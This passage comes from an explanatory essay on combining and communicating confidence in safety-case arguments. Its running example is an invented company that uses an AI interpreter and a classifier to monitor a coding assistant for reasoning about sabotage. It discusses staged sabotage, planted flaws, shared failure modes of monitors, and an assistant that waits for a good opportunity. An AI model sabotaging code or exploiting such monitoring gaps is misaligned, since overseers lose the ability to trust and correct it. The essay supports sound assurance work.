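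They also admit that the simple rules behave oddly. Under the product rule, the confidence in any claim is the product of the confidences at the bottom of the tree beneath that claim. Rearranging the tree without changing those confidences has no effect, and removing any part of it raises the result. If the invented company deleted W3, its figure would rise from 0.77 to 0.86, even though it would have stopped asking whether the interpreter reported everything it found.

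Bloomfield and Rushby answer that without W3 the useful claim no longer follows, so the argument would fail the soundness check before anyone calculated a number. This is convincing for W3, but it doesn't remove the bias when two sound arguments differ in detail. If one team treats W3 as a single claim at 0.90, and another divides it into four parts at 0.95 each, the second team gets 0.81 despite working more carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise a figure when smaller steps have better justification, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce. The numbers are therefore safest for comparing two versions of the same argument with the same claims.

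Under the soundness rule, the company also can't use 0.77 to justify the trial until it resolves D11, though it can use the figure to plan its work. While D11 is unresolved, the side-claims are unsupported, and a strict assessor would give the top claim a confidence of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby's software still lets assessors keep or reduce the figure for a challenged claim so that they can keep exploring the case.

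### What to do when confidence is too low

The most direct response is to reduce the largest doubt. If the company raised its confidence in W3 from 0.90 to 0.98, for example by replacing more of the interpreter's free search with scripts, the product would rise from 0.77 to 0.84. Making the human review perfect would raise it only to 0.79. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from similar calculations that all the claims supporting a step need about the same level of confidence. To reach 0.95 confidence in the useful claim, the company would need almost 0.99 in each side-claim.

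The invented company could also weaken the claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast a claim that a system poses no cyber risk with one that the probability of harm above a stated amount is at most some percentage. A developer can usually be more confident in the second. The company might claim only that the assistant did not reason about *the kinds of sabotage the company had staged*. If this raised W2 to 0.98, the product would be 0.82. But the doubt about other kinds would move to a higher step unless the company narrowed the top claim too, for example by keeping the assistant away from code for logins and backups. The company would also have to confirm that the narrower claim is still enough to justify the trial.

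People could redo part of the machine's work, for example by labelling the 2,000 features that are more active during staged sabotage. This would strengthen W1 and part of W3. It wouldn't strengthen W2, because people would be reading features from the same dictionary, and it would still rely on staged sabotage to choose the features.

Another option is for the company to keep running the interpreter and investigating every alarm, but not to count a clean report as evidence of safety. This makes sense because people can check an alarm much more easily than a clean report. The company would have to support the top claim in some other way, such as by having engineers check every change the assistant makes. While D11 is open, this is the safest of these four options.

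### Adding a second line of argument

Safety engineers call separate arguments for the same claim "legs". Goodenough and colleagues observe that arguments with several legs seem to give people more confidence, and in 2013 they were still investigating how their approach could explain this. The Baconian count doesn't reflect this added confidence. In the keypad case, the design review alone might be enough to support the claim, but the count still includes the open defeaters about the logs.

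Suppose that the invented company builds a second leg for the useful claim from a classifier that reads the assistant's raw activity, and is 0.80 confident that this argument works. The claim has support if at least one leg works. If the legs fail independently, the confidence is

$$1 - (1 - 0.77)(1 - 0.80) \approx 0.95.$$

If the failures coincide as much as possible, the second leg fails only when the first does. The confidence is then 0.80, the same as for the second leg alone.

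The company may have tested both legs on planted flaws. If D11 has a probability of 0.1 and would break both legs, and their other failures are independent, the combined confidence is about 0.89. The second leg gives no protection against a failure that breaks both, so a shared cause does more damage here than among the side-claims, where overlapping failures left more situations without any failure.

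The company must also add the second leg to the calculation correctly. If it added the classifier as one more necessary subclaim, the product rule would *lower* the confidence to $0.77 \times 0.80 \approx 0.62$. Barrett and colleagues suggest a "confidence-building" block for when two subclaims rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. To justify using that block, the company would have to explain why the two legs are unlikely to fail together. A leg that tests whether its engineers catch harmful changes would probably share fewer weaknesses with the interpreter than a second method of reading the assistant's activity would. That leg would also support the top claim directly, because it concerns what gets into the company's code rather than what the assistant reasoned about.

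### Telling a decision-maker

The person who approves the trial may never read the argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, agreement among experts and numerical confidence. They would add a short written explanation and possibly a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator gives a judgement and the reasons for it, the doubts they explored, and the evidence that could prove the judgement wrong.

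Separate ratings are better than one overall score because they show when a careful argument still leaves a lot of doubt. But a manager might let three good ratings make up for a low one, so the company should say which doubts would stop the trial on their own. It should also set its threshold before calculating anything. Diemert and Weber ask why 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not, and a company that already knows its result will be tempted to choose a threshold that the result meets.

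A manager may also misunderstand what the number measures. Diemert and Weber give the example of someone who takes 0.93 confidence to mean a 0.07 probability that the system will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how confidence relates to the probability of failure for ordinary faults. If there is a 0.1 probability that a system is faulty, and a faulty system fails on one use in 100, the probability of failure on a given use is $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. This calculation doesn't apply easily to sabotage, because an assistant that waits for a good opportunity wouldn't fail at random.

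Barrett and colleagues advise stating the chance that something goes wrong, since people take more risks when they hear only the chance that it goes well. For the invented company, a suitable note might read:

> An AI interpreter found no sign that the assistant reasoned about sabotage in the recorded transcripts. We estimate up to a 25% chance that our argument for trusting this result fails somewhere. This is not the chance that the assistant will sabotage our code. The weakest part of the argument is the interpreter's search, and people have read only 400 of the million features. The estimate is a judgement that includes a guess about whether the interpreter can find flaws that nobody planted, which we have not been able to test. Until we can, we do not count the clean result as a reason to approve the trial.

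The note gives the result of summing the doubts because that figure doesn't depend on how the failures are related. It also shows the manager which step a machine performed and how little of it people checked.

Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such messages on the people who will use them, and keeping the people who wrote the messages out of the feedback rounds. The company could ask a few managers to read the note and explain the 25% in their own words. If they say the assistant has a one-in-four chance of sabotaging the code, the company needs to rewrite the note.
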